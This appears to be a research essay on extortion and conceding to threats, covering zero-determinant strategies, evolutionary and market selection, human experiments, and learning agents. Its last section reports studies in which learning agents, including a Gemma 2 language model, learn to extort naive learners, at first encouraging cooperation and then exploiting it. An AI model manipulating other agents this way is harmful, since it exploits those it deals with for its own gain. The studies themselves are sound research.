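### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have found a more general way to make giving in the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is always better in a single round, but players who meet repeatedly can base their choices on what the other has done.

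In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of rules for the repeated game that let one player fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called them zero-determinant strategies, after the determinants in their proof. Extortion strategies belong to this family. If a player's surplus is its average payoff minus the 1 that mutual defection would bring, an extortioner enforces

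extortioner's surplus = χ × other player's surplus,

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the extortioner gains three points for every point that the other player gains.

Press and Dyson's rule for χ = 3 needs to remember only the last round.

| Extortioner's last move | Other player's last move | Surpluses in that round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
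| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 and 2 | 11/13 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 and 4 | 1/2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 and −1 | 7/26 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 and 0 | 0 |

This works because the extortioner changes its chance of cooperating after each round by its own surplus minus three times the other player's, divided by 26. The change starts from 1 if it just cooperated and from 0 if it just defected. After mutual cooperation the change is (2 − 6)/26 = −4/26, so the chance falls from 1 to 22/26, or 11/13. The other rows follow in the same way. A probability cannot keep rising or falling for ever, so over a long game these changes must average zero. The extortioner's surplus minus three times the other player's must therefore also average zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof along these lines without determinants.

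Against someone who always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating altogether, and both get 1. If the other player cooperates at random half the time, the extortioner averages 2.56 and the other player 1.52. If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the other player averages 1.91. Two ordinary cooperators would get 3 each. Complete compliance is the best reply to an extortioner who will not change, and a player who adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score may end up adopting it.

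### Extortioners in a single population

Extortion tends to limit its own spread within a single population. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often, and two extortioners earn only 1 each. In a population of extortioners with χ = 3 and unconditional cooperators, both types average about 2.5 when four in nine players are extortioners. Above that share, extortioners earn less than cooperators.

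Other strategies can remove extortioners altogether. Hilbe and colleagues studied the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up some payoff to give the other player a larger one. They set extortioners against players who always cooperate, always defect, copy the other's last move (tit-for-tat) or follow "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round. None of the game's Nash equilibria includes extortioners. When players tended to copy more successful members of the whole population and occasionally tried a random strategy, extortioners were never the most common type. They did help cooperation get started, because they earn as much as everyone else among constant defectors and so can become common by drift, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them.

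The winners in this contest do not resist extortion particularly well. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and χ = 3, a win-stay, lose-shift player averages about 1.45 against an extortioner, who gets about 2.36. The win-stay, lose-shift player loses that match but gets 3 against its own kind, while extortioners get only 1 against each other. So selection can remove extortioners from a population without making the survivors any harder to extort if extortioners return from outside.

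Very small populations are an exception, because making a rival poorer helps a player there almost as much as becoming richer. Win-stay, lose-shift does better than extortion only if there are more than 1 + χ players, which means more than four when χ = 3. Hilbe and colleagues also let players use any rule that depends only on the last round. With their parameter values, evolution no longer favoured extortion once the population had more than ten members.

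*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) reports a tournament of 204 strategies in which winning matches was also a poor guide to survival. The extortion strategy with χ = 3 won 86 per cent of its matches but ranked 202nd by score, with 1.81 points per round. The best strategies averaged about 2.94 points per round and won only about a fifth of their matches. They cooperated with strong opponents and extorted weak ones, and simulated selection favoured this mixture. A player that gives in could therefore lose a lot even in a population where unconditional extortion has died out.

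### Two populations and the Red King effect

Threateners and targets often come from separate populations, as parasites and hosts do. This changes the result, because extortioners then never have to play against each other. But once they have turned the other side into cooperators, they could earn more by always defecting. If they switch to that, the other side stops cooperating, so extortion lasts only if the extortioners don't switch.

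Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and symbionts, organisms that live inside them, and varied how fast each side evolved. When both evolved at a similar pace, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first by adjusting quickly to their hosts, but in the long run the hosts evolved extortion strategies and the symbionts evolved to cooperate with them. With the parameters of one such simulation, the hosts took more than 90 per cent of the surplus.

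Biologists call this the Red King effect, in which the side that evolves more slowly gets the larger share. A population that hardly changes is in effect committed to its behaviour, so the faster population adapts to it. The name plays on the Red Queen effect, in which a species has to keep evolving just to hold its place.

The threat game has a similar property. Suppose that threateners always carry out their threats and cannot recognise refusers, so e = 1 and r = 0. As before, x is the share of targets who concede, and a threat earns 3x − 1.5 on average. Let y be the share of threateners who make threats and s the speed at which targets change relative to threateners. Conceders then do better than refusers by 8y, so under replicator dynamics

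rate of change of x = s × x × (1 − x) × 8y

rate of change of y = y × (1 − y) × (3x − 1.5).

Suppose 20 per cent of targets concede at first and 10 per cent of threateners make threats. Threats initially lose money, so they become rarer, but conceding spreads while any remain. If targets change half as fast as threateners (s = 0.5), the threats die out when about 30 per cent of targets concede. If both sides change at the same speed (s = 1), more than half of the targets concede before the threats are gone. Threats then become profitable, and the populations move towards universal threats and universal conceding. With these starting shares, the outcome changes at about s = 0.8.

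This weakens the optimists' point that AI systems can adapt much faster than animals. Fast adaptation helps a target when refusing already benefits it. But if threateners are slow to change and carry out their threats, fast adaptation makes targets concede sooner, when targets that adapted slowly might have kept refusing until the threats stopped.

### Extortion among neighbours

In the single-population models, any player could meet any other. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, placed cooperators, defectors and extortioners on networks, including a square grid, where each player met only its neighbours. When players imitated more successful neighbours, extortioners again did badly. They died out wherever cooperators could survive, and where cooperators could not survive, defectors were much more likely than extortioners to take over.

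The result changed when each player could instead try any of the three strategies and switch if it would do better against its current neighbours. Without extortioners, cooperators disappeared once they had to give up 0.09 to provide a benefit of 1.09. With extortioners present, some cooperators survived even when they had to give up 1 to provide 2. A cooperator surrounded by defectors has a negative payoff, but one surrounded by extortioners gets more than it would by defecting. When players switch strategies this way, those who give in survive selection alongside the extortioners who exploit them.

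Stubborn targets can still do well in a structured population. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied a grid of unconditional cooperators, extortioners and "unbending" players. An unbending player follows a fixed rule that makes an extortioner earn less the more it demands, so the extortioner does best by asking for an equal split. The rule in this study came from a machine-learning search. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, but only about half the time after the other player alone has defected.

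When only extortioners and unconditional cooperators competed, extortioners with a large enough extortion factor (χ) made up about half of the population in the long run. When unbending players were also present and χ was 4, they became the most common type and extortioners fell below a third of the population. These results assume weak selection.

An unbending player scores less in each match with an extortioner than it would by complying. With the rules given above and χ = 3, it gets about 1.3 instead of 1.91. The extortioner averages only about 1.9, while a fair offer would have brought it 3. The unbending player's advantage comes from reducing the extortioner's payoff and from doing well with other cooperative players.

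### How far extortion strategies resemble threats

Like a threatener, an extortioner makes its treatment of the other player depend on compliance, and mutual defection hurts both sides, as carrying out a threat does. But it is unclear whether a player who complies with an extortioner is a victim. Full compliance earns that player an average of 1.91, compared with 1 under mutual defection and 3 under ordinary cooperation. Extortion is therefore a hard bargain if the baseline is mutual defection, but closer to a threat if the baseline is ordinary cooperation. By contrast, a restaurant owner who gives a threatening diner a free meal would have been better off if the diner had never approached her.

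The losses from refusing also differ. A player who refuses to cooperate at all gives up the 0.91 it would have earned by complying, while an owner who refuses a threat that is certain to be carried out loses 10 to save 2. An extortioner also announces nothing, so the other player has to discover its rule over many rounds, which neither side can do when a threat happens only once.

The largest difference is in how much the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. A diner who posts his review loses by it, so he needs some other reason to follow through. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more in the round itself, and the extortioner loses only later, when it misses out on cooperation. A cowbird that wrecks a warbler's nest may even gain at once, because the warbler builds a new nest in which the cowbird can lay. The extortioner and the cowbird therefore have a reason to carry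 out the harm that many human threateners lack. Their examples support conceding most strongly where the two sides will meet again and the threatener loses little by punishing a refusal.

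## Why can selection against conceding be slow or stop part-way?

When refusing is better for an agent than conceding, as it is when e = 0.1 and r = 0, selection works against conceding wherever agents meet threats. But it may still leave many conceders in the population, or take so long that high-stakes threats arrive first.

### Selection against conceding removes its own cause

With these values a threatener gains 1.5 from each conceder. Each refuser costs him the 0.5 he spent on making the threat, plus 0.1 on average for carrying it out. If a share x of targets concede, he gets

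1.5x − 0.6(1 − x) = 2.1x − 0.6

per threat, which is positive only when x is above about 29 per cent.

Suppose 90 per cent of the restaurant owners in a town concede to threats, and diners stop making threats as soon as doing so leaves them worse off. Conceding becomes rarer while the threats continue, but once it has fallen to 29 per cent, the threats stop. Conceding then no longer has any disadvantage, so selection stops removing the remaining owners who would hand over a meal if a diner threatened them.

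How far conceders decline depends on how quickly threateners stop making threats. If threateners also change by replicator dynamics, some keep making threats for a while after it becomes unprofitable, and conceders continue to decline. If half of the targets concede at first, half of the threateners make threats, and both sides change at the same speed, conceders fall to about 3 per cent before the threats die out.

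Drift can make conceders more common again once threats stop. Suppose that 1 per cent of owners retire in each period, and that their successors are as likely to concede as to refuse. Without threats, the share of conceders rises from 3 to 29 per cent in about 79 periods. Threats then become worthwhile again, and new threats reduce the share.

If some threateners keep making threats at random, the waves settle into a steady balance. When random newcomers are equally common on both sides, about 18 per cent of targets go on conceding indefinitely. Making newcomers rarer on both sides does not lower this share, because fewer random threats also mean weaker selection. The share settles at about 27 per cent if newcomers are ten times as common among targets as among threateners, and at about 5 per cent if the ratio is reversed.

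Selection removes more conceders when threateners are better at recognising refusers. A threatener who recognises most refusers wastes few threats on them, so making threats remains profitable even when few conceders are left. With r = 0.9, threats are profitable until conceders fall below about 4 per cent of targets, and with r = 1 they are profitable as long as any conceder is left. The halt at 29 per cent is therefore a problem mainly where threateners cannot tell refusers from conceders.

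### Empty threats that nobody tests

Conceding can also last because agents who concede never find out that the threat was empty. Economists study this with the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten described in 1978. A chain is the only seller in a town and threatens a price war if a rival opens a shop there. A price war would hurt the chain too, so if the rival did open, the chain would do better to share the market. The rival concedes by staying out and refuses by entering.

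*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) works out how selection acts in a game with this structure. In its version, a rival gets 2 by staying out, 3 by entering if the chain gives way, and 0 by entering if the chain starts a price war. The chain gets 2 if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, the chain gets 1 by giving way and 0 by starting a price war.

Let x be the share of rivals that stay out and e the share of chains that would fight. Entering earns 3(1 − e) on average, so staying out is better when e is above one third. Under replicator dynamics

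rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (3e − 1)

rate of change of e = −e × (1 − e) × (1 − x).

The factor 1 − x in the second equation is the share of rivals that enter. It appears there because a chain's readiness to fight lowers its payoff only when a rival enters. If half of the chains would fight and half of the rivals enter, e falls at a rate of 0.125 per period. If instead only one rival in a hundred enters, e falls at a rate of 0.0025. Entry also becomes rarer over time, because rivals do better by staying out.

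Which side gives way first depends on the starting shares. If 80 per cent of rivals stay out at first and 60 per cent of chains would fight, entry dies out while about 52 per cent of chains would still fight. If only half of the rivals stay out at first, that share rises to about 77 per cent, but by then entrants have challenged so many chains that fewer than a third would fight. Entry then spreads until every rival enters and no chain fights.

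Fighting is weakly dominated, meaning it never does better than giving way and does worse against some opponents. Selection is much more reliable against a strictly dominated strategy, which does worse than some alternative against every opponent. *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Cabrales, 2000) proved that replicator dynamics eliminate strictly dominated strategies in the long run, even if random shocks never stop. In the threat game with e = 0.1 and r = 0, conceding is only weakly dominated, because it lowers an agent's payoff only when a threat arrives.

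Gale and his co-authors suspected that the survival of empty threats might be an artefact of replicator dynamics, which let entry become so rare that hardly anyone is left to test a chain. Real populations always contain a few agents that try something odd, so they steadily added random behaviour on both sides. Random entrants cause losses for chains that fight, but random changes among the chains push the share of fighters back towards a half, which is enough to make entry unprofitable.

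The result depends on how common random behaviour is among the chains compared with their rivals. If it is equally common in both groups, the only stable outcome is that rivals enter and chains give way. If it is more than about 5.8 times as common among the chains, the empty threat can also survive, however little randomness there is in total. If it is ten times as common, the paper's formula implies that about 47 per cent of chains would still be ready to fight.

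Gale and colleagues expect such an imbalance because agents make more mistakes when less is at stake, and a chain's plan for dealing with entrants has little effect on its income when hardly any rivals enter. This is plausible, but the outcome is sensitive to the payoffs. If entering against a passive chain earned 5 instead of 3, a rival facing an even mix of fighting and passive chains would enter, and the empty threat would stop deterring entry unless the chains' mistakes were biased towards fighting.

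The same game is also an ultimatum game with two possible offers, where the rival is the proposer and the chain is the responder. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* cautions against using such simplifications naively, but finds that the full game contains a set of these small games with dynamics of the same form. Gale and his co-authors also simulated a fuller version, in which players divided 40 units and every possible offer and demand was equally common at the start. Proposers ended up offering 9 units when the rate of random behaviour was 1 per cent among proposers and 10 per cent among responders, and 2 units when the rates were swapped.

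Weak selection in that game helps the side that refuses, as it does the fair players described by Nowak and his co-authors. In the chain-store game it helps the threatener instead, because the threatener's readiness to do harm goes untested. Weak selection preserves whatever disposition nobody tests, so it can protect stubborn targets as well as bluffing threateners.

It also makes a population's behaviour a poor guide to its members' dispositions. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, found that equilibria tend to form connected sets when they differ only in what agents would do in situations that do not arise. A population can drift along such a set without any visible change. Two towns may both be free of threats even though 1 per cent of owners would concede in one and 25 per cent in the other.

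The apparent outcome also depends on how long an observer watches. In the simulations, offers quickly settled at around a fifth of the sum, even when they later fell almost to nothing. Gale and his co-authors distinguish this medium run from the long run, when learning reaches an equilibrium, and from an "ultralong run", when rare shocks move the population from one equilibrium to another. They expect empty threats to disappear in the ultralong run, but think it is too long to matter for the experiments they wanted to explain.

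### Rare threats select weakly

Most diners leave a tip even in a restaurant they will never visit again. Gale and his co-authors use this habit to explain how people can go on giving away money they could keep. The sums are so small, and the occasions so infrequent, that selection cannot remove the habit against a background of random behaviour. Conceding to rare threats could last for the same reason.

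Replicator dynamics give the time that selection needs. Let s now stand for the refusers' growth advantage, the amount by which their growth rate exceeds that of conceders. If s is constant, the ratio of refusers to conceders is multiplied by the exponential of s in each unit of time. When refusers make up 1 per cent of the population this ratio is 1 to 99, and when they make up 99 per cent it is 99 to 1. It has to grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801, whose natural logarithm is about 9.2, so

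time from 1 per cent to 99 per cent = 9.2 / s.

With e = 0.1 and r = 0, refusing yields 1 more unit of payoff per threat than conceding. If one dealing in ten involves a threat, and each unit of payoff adds one unit to the growth rate, s is 0.1 and the change takes about 92 dealings per agent. If only one dealing in 10,000 does, s is 0.0001 and the change takes about 92,000. These figures assume a constant rate of threats, but threats may well stop once conceders are scarce.

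Random change can almost cancel weak selection. Suppose that in each period newcomers replace one agent in a thousand, and each newcomer is equally likely to concede or refuse. In the long run, about 0.5 per cent of agents concede when s is 0.1, but more than 47 per cent do when s is 0.0001.

The frequency of threats sets an upper limit on how fast ruin can select against conceding, however much each threat can destroy, because an agent can lose everything only once. Suppose one dealing in 10,000 brings a threat that ruins any agent that concedes, while agents that refuse lose nothing. Conceders then disappear at a rate of one in 10,000 per dealing, so s is again 0.0001.

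The small number of agents also makes selection harder. If ten agents have 1,000 dealings each, and one dealing in 10,000 brings such a threat, the chance that none of them faces one is more than one in three. In that case, selection cannot favor agents that would refuse over agents that would concede. When a threat does arrive, the damage depends on what the target controls, and chance may determine whether the target is an agent that concedes.

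This matters most for the optimists' premise about timing, because threats against a power grid or a government are much rarer than demands for a free meal.

### How slowly markets select

Economists have long made the same kind of argument about bad decisions in general. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that a business whose behaviour is consistent with maximising its returns will prosper and gain resources, while others lose them. Financial economists similarly argued that investors with accurate forecasts would grow rich and come to set prices. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this idea the market selection hypothesis and survey attempts to prove it.

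Their basic example has two possible events, A and B. In each period, investors save the same fraction of their wealth and bet it on the two events, dividing it according to the probabilities they believe in. Suppose that A and B are equally likely. One investor knows this, and the other believes that A has a 60 per cent chance.

The mistaken investor's wealth relative to her rival's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, whenever A happens and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, whenever B happens. One A and one B together multiply it by 0.96, so it falls by about 2 per cent per period on average. If she starts with 99 per cent of their joint wealth, her rival takes about 450 periods on average to reach 99 per cent.

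If she believes that A has a 51 per cent chance, the same shift takes about 46,000 periods. An error a tenth as large reduces her growth rate by only about a hundredth as much, because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. The 450 periods would take less than two years if the investors bet every trading day, but 450 years if they bet once a year.

In more general models, the hypothesis holds under strict conditions. Blume and Easley credit Sandroni with showing in 2000 that, among equally patient investors, if some have correct expectations, only they survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event. In these economies, survival depends only on people's beliefs and how much they value future consumption.

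Patience can outweigh a mistake even here. Suppose the investor who believes in the 60 per cent chance values consumption next period at 97 per cent of consumption now, while the correct investor values it at 95 per cent. The mistaken investor then saves more, just enough to offset her losing bets. In the long run she owns nearly everything, and prices reflect her mistaken belief. A small advantage in price or speed could likewise offset what an agent loses by conceding to threats.

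Selection between learners is even slower. Blume and Easley consider Bayesian investors, who update their beliefs correctly on each observation. Some have more unknown quantities to estimate than others. All of them approach the truth, but those with more to estimate do so more slowly, and the market eventually drives them out. The gap between two learners shrinks as both improve, so selection weakens over time. If the slower learner has one extra quantity to estimate, its relative wealth falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of time. For that wealth to fall a hundredfold, the elapsed time must grow 10,000-fold.

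In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), Hongjun Yan modelled investors who misjudge the economy's average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones cannot survive in the long run, but with realistic values in the model, he found their elimination "excessively slow". Survival also depends on patience and attitude to risk, so if investors' preferences differ even slightly, one whose beliefs stay far from the truth may come to dominate the market.

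Mistaken investors can also end up with most of the wealth when markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot bet on every outcome. Blume and Easley construct an example in which one investor knows that an asset will double her money, while another wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because of his error, and she has no way to bet against him. They start with equal wealth, but by the tenth period she has less than 3 per cent of their combined wealth.

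Threats resemble an incomplete market in that agents who refuse them don't collect what others lose by giving in. In a complete market, the money an investor loses on a bad bet goes to investors who know better. But when a restaurant owner gives a threatening diner a free meal, the diner gets the benefit. A neighbouring owner who refuses such threats is no richer, and gains on the first owner only because the first owner is poorer.

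Markets also select for growth, which can differ from average payoff. Blume and Easley make this point against DeLong and three co-authors, who argued that overconfident traders may survive because they take more risk and earn higher average returns. Traders who maximise the average logarithm of their returns have the best chance of surviving in the long run, and a single near-total loss lowers that average sharply.

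This can reverse the advantage of refusing. Consider an agent that owns 11 and meets threats with e = 0.1 and r = 0. If it concedes, it loses 2 and keeps 9/11 of its wealth. If it refuses, it loses nothing nine times in ten, but one time in ten it keeps only 1/11. Over ten threats that take the same proportions of its wealth, conceding leaves it with about 13 per cent of its original wealth, and refusing typically leaves it with about 9 per cent. An agent loses less on average by refusing, but if it owns less than about 12, its wealth grows faster in the long run if it concedes. Agents that own much more than the threatened harm do better by refusing.

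These results concern investors with mistaken beliefs, who lose a little on every bet, whereas a conceder loses only when a threatener finds it. If markets take a long time to remove errors that cost money in every period, they will probably take longer to remove one that costs money only occasionally.

### What makes selection faster

More frequent threats are the simplest way to speed up selection against conceding. Ten times as many threats per dealing raise s tenfold and cut the time to takeover to a tenth. Frequent threats also keep selection acting on dispositions that would otherwise drift.

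Agents can copy one another's policies much faster than conceders lose their resources. A restaurant owner who hears that her neighbour refused a threat and lost nothing can change her policy that evening, long before either restaurant goes out of business. Blume and Easley deliberately leave copying out of their models, but note that its speed relative to trading varies. Houses in Ithaca, New York, change hands slowly enough that people may learn from one another faster than the market moves wealth between them. In developed financial markets, trading may be much faster than learning.

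The rule for copying affects the direction of selection as well as its speed. Suppose owners copy whoever did better the last time each met a threat, without asking by how much. With e = 0.1, a refuser does better than a conceder nine times in ten, so refusing spreads quickly. With e = 0.3, a refuser still does better seven times in ten, even though refusers now lose 3 per threat on average and conceders only 2. Copying recent winners can therefore spread refusing where conceding is the better policy, because most refusers escaped the heavy loss the last time they were threatened.

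Copying a winner also spreads practices that didn't cause its success. If a restaurant prospers because of its cook, owners who copy it will also adopt its policy on threats, and whether that policy is to concede or refuse will be almost random.

Larger payoff differences speed selection up directly, and they may also reduce drift. In one set of simulations, Gale and his co-authors made random behaviour rarer as the gap between a player's best and worst strategies widened. Similarly, an owner who might lose a week's takings has more reason to think about her policy than one who might lose a bowl of soup. Their results also depend on agents responding gradually to payoff differences. If every agent switched at once to the better strategy, however small the difference, a handful of entrants would make every chain give up its empty threat.

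## Does learning make agents harder or easier to coerce?

A restaurant owner can learn faster than competitive selection works. But a diner who threatens her controls some of the experience she learns from, so he can teach her to give in.

Suppose that the same diner comes back every week. The owner knows that she loses c = 2 by conceding, and she keeps a running estimate of how much she loses by refusing. The estimate starts at 0, and after each refusal she moves it 30 per cent of the way towards her latest loss. On the diner's first visit she refuses his demand and he posts his review. She loses d = 10, so her estimate rises to 3, which is more than she loses by conceding. She concedes from then on, so she never finds out whether he would post a second review.

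The diner loses 1.5 on the first visit and gains 1.5 on every later one. If he were never coming back, posting the review would lose him k = 1 and gain him nothing. He would also have no reason to post it if the owner refused every week, whatever had happened the week before. An agent that adjusts to its own recent payoffs gives others a reason to train it, so the owner's way of learning raises e, the probability that the diner carries out his threat.

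### A simple learner and a fixed extortioner

Extortion strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also train learners, though partly by rewarding them. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) used a computer program that always defects after the other player has defected. After the other player has cooperated, the program cooperates with probability 9/13 if it also cooperated in that round, and 7/13 if it defected. With the usual payoffs, its extortion factor (χ) is again 3.

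A learner that always defects against this program gets 1 per round. If it cooperates once, it gets 0 in that round, 1 less than by defecting. But the program then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/13, and if it does, a learner that has gone back to defecting gets 5 instead of 1. The average gain is 4 × 7/13, or about 2.15, so cooperating once leaves the learner about 1.15 better off.

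The same holds for further steps, as the averages for a learner that cooperates at random in a given share of rounds show.

| Share of rounds in which the learner cooperates | Learner's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Once the learner cooperates in every round, a single defection raises its immediate payoff by about 1.64 but loses it about 2.26 in later rounds. A learner that makes small changes and keeps those that raise its average payoff will therefore end up complying fully. It has no reason to stop earlier unless it cares about something other than its own score, such as the extortioner's score.

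### People against extortionate programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski paid 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg to play 60 rounds each against a program. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. Thirty students faced one of two extortionate programs, and the other thirty faced one of two generous ones, which always cooperated after the student had cooperated and occasionally forgave a defection. Against all four programs, students could earn the most by always cooperating.

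| Program | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 16 | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, but less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner would have averaged about 37 cents against a fully compliant student. Students cooperated in only 34 per cent of rounds against extortionate programs, compared with 68 per cent against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated, and fewer than 14 per cent cooperated every time.

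The students lost money by resisting. According to Hilbe and colleagues, cooperating ten percentage points less often reduced the strong extortioner's payoff by 2.9 cents per round and the student's own by 1.1 cents. They regard this as costly punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Some of the resistance may instead have been habit. Students cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time otherwise, and a player who copies the other's last move will defect often against an opponent that defects often.

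Punishment also required a much smaller sacrifice here than in the threat game. Each cent that a student gave up took about 2.6 cents from the extortioner. In the threat game, an owner who refuses a threat that is certain to be carried out loses 8 more than by conceding, while the diner ends up only 3 worse off. The students' readiness to give up a few cents is weak evidence of what people would do when punishment requires that much sacrifice.

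In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that 60 rounds had been too few for students to learn, and that students might treat a machine differently from a person. They recruited 256 students to play against the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs. Some games lasted 60 rounds and others 500, and only some students knew they were playing against a computer.

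When the game was long and students knew about the computer, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. Students facing extortion cooperated in 56 per cent of the first 100 rounds and 76 per cent of the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds the extortionate program averaged 3.13 points, more than the 3 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. It outscored the generous program only when both conditions held. In short games, students who knew about the computer gave both programs similar scores, and when students did not know, the generous program scored higher even over 500 rounds.

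More experience therefore made people easier to extort, at least when they had no person to resent or teach a lesson. Complying was the right choice if they only wanted money, because the program was fixed and refusing could not change it.

### When people extort each other

A human extortioner might give up if the other player resists. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), 102 students played 49 rounds in pairs, with the same payoffs in cents. Fifteen pairs played the ordinary game. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player, known to both, could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10 per cent ahead. In the other 18, either player could win the bonus.

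Players cooperated in 55 per cent of rounds without the bonus and in 35 per cent with either form of it. Without the bonus, Becks and Milinski found nine players whose behaviour resembled a generous strategy and no sign of extortion. With it, they found 19 who behaved much like extortioners. The partners of these 19 often defected in response, although full cooperation would have earned them more. Even so, the extortioners were no more likely to answer cooperation with cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. Where only one player could win the bonus, they became less likely to do so.

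The partners' resistance did reduce what extortion earned. Before the €10 bonus was added, the extortioners had made less than the generous players in the ordinary game, and only the bonus put them ahead. The researchers identified extortioners partly by whether they finished at least 10 per cent ahead, so the 19 don't fairly represent everyone who tried extortion. Their behaviour also only approximately matched the mathematical definition of extortion.

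The bonus works like the outside motives that raise e in the threat game. A diner who gains only free meals may stop after a few refusals, but one whose friends admire him for beating restaurant owners has a reason to continue.

Unequal power has a similar effect. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) classified 13 of 29 players in the stronger position as extortioners. They earned an average of 27.1 cents per round, while the other 16 earned 22.1. Players matched with an extortioner earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1, yet they cooperated in 59 per cent of rounds. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people often try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed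 cooperation.

Becks and Milinski also asked players how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Where one player could win the bonus, partners rated the extortioners 5.1 on average, while the extortioners rated their partners 2.75. If players could choose whom to meet, extortioners would lose partners, but players who had given in would attract more extortioners.

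### Programs that learn to shape other learners

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a high reward. A naive learner treats the other players as a fixed part of its surroundings, even if they are learning too. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues published a method called LOLA, in which a program accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other player learns next. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

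*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why such programs sometimes cooperate. A learning-aware agent observed a naive learner adjusting its behaviour over many games, and learned to extort it. In one set of simulations, the agent first encouraged the naive learner to cooperate, then exploited that cooperation towards the end. When two agents that had learned extortion in this way trained against each other, both became cooperative because each rewarded the other for cooperating more.

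Groups that mixed naive learners with learning-aware agents came to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. Meulemans and colleagues concluded that an agent needs to meet naive learners to discover that its actions can change what others do later, and needs to meet other extortioners to move from extortion to cooperation.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results without dividing agents into these two kinds. Their agents were small neural networks that remembered everything that had happened in a 100-round game. Such a network can change its behaviour during a game while its weights, the internal numbers learned in training, stay fixed. This is called in-context learning, and large language models do it too.

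The researchers first trained an agent against many randomly chosen fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy within a single game and switch to the best reply. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it, and the second agent learned to extort the first. The first agent could no longer change between games, but adapting within each game was enough to make it vulnerable.

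In this version of the game, mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round and mutual defection 0. The extorting agent earned about 0.9 per round with the researchers' own training method and about 1.25 with a standard method, which is more than it would have got from mutual cooperation.

When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. Agents also learned to cooperate if, from the start, they played half their games against fixed strategies and half against another learner. If the researchers told the agents whom they were facing, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. Weis and colleagues conclude that agents became cooperative because they had to adapt during play and could therefore be influenced. The effect was less reliable with the standard training method, where some pairs of extorting agents later fell back into mutual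 defection.

Mutual extortion probably would not produce a good outcome in the threat game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can reward the other by cooperating and punish it by defecting, so each can pressure the other. The restaurant owner can only refuse, and she has no equally damaging threat to make in return.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* whether language models can shape each other's learning. They used two copies of Gemma 2, a small model from Google, which chose each move by producing a single letter. They retrained one copy, the naive learner, after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes. They retrained it only after five games, to maximise its total score across all five.

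| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner did worse than under ordinary extortion, because it ended with 0.10 when always defecting would have earned it at least 1. The shaper first cooperated enough to keep the learner cooperating, then gradually stopped. A learner that rarely defects has few chances to discover that defecting would now be better, which may be why this one did not recover.

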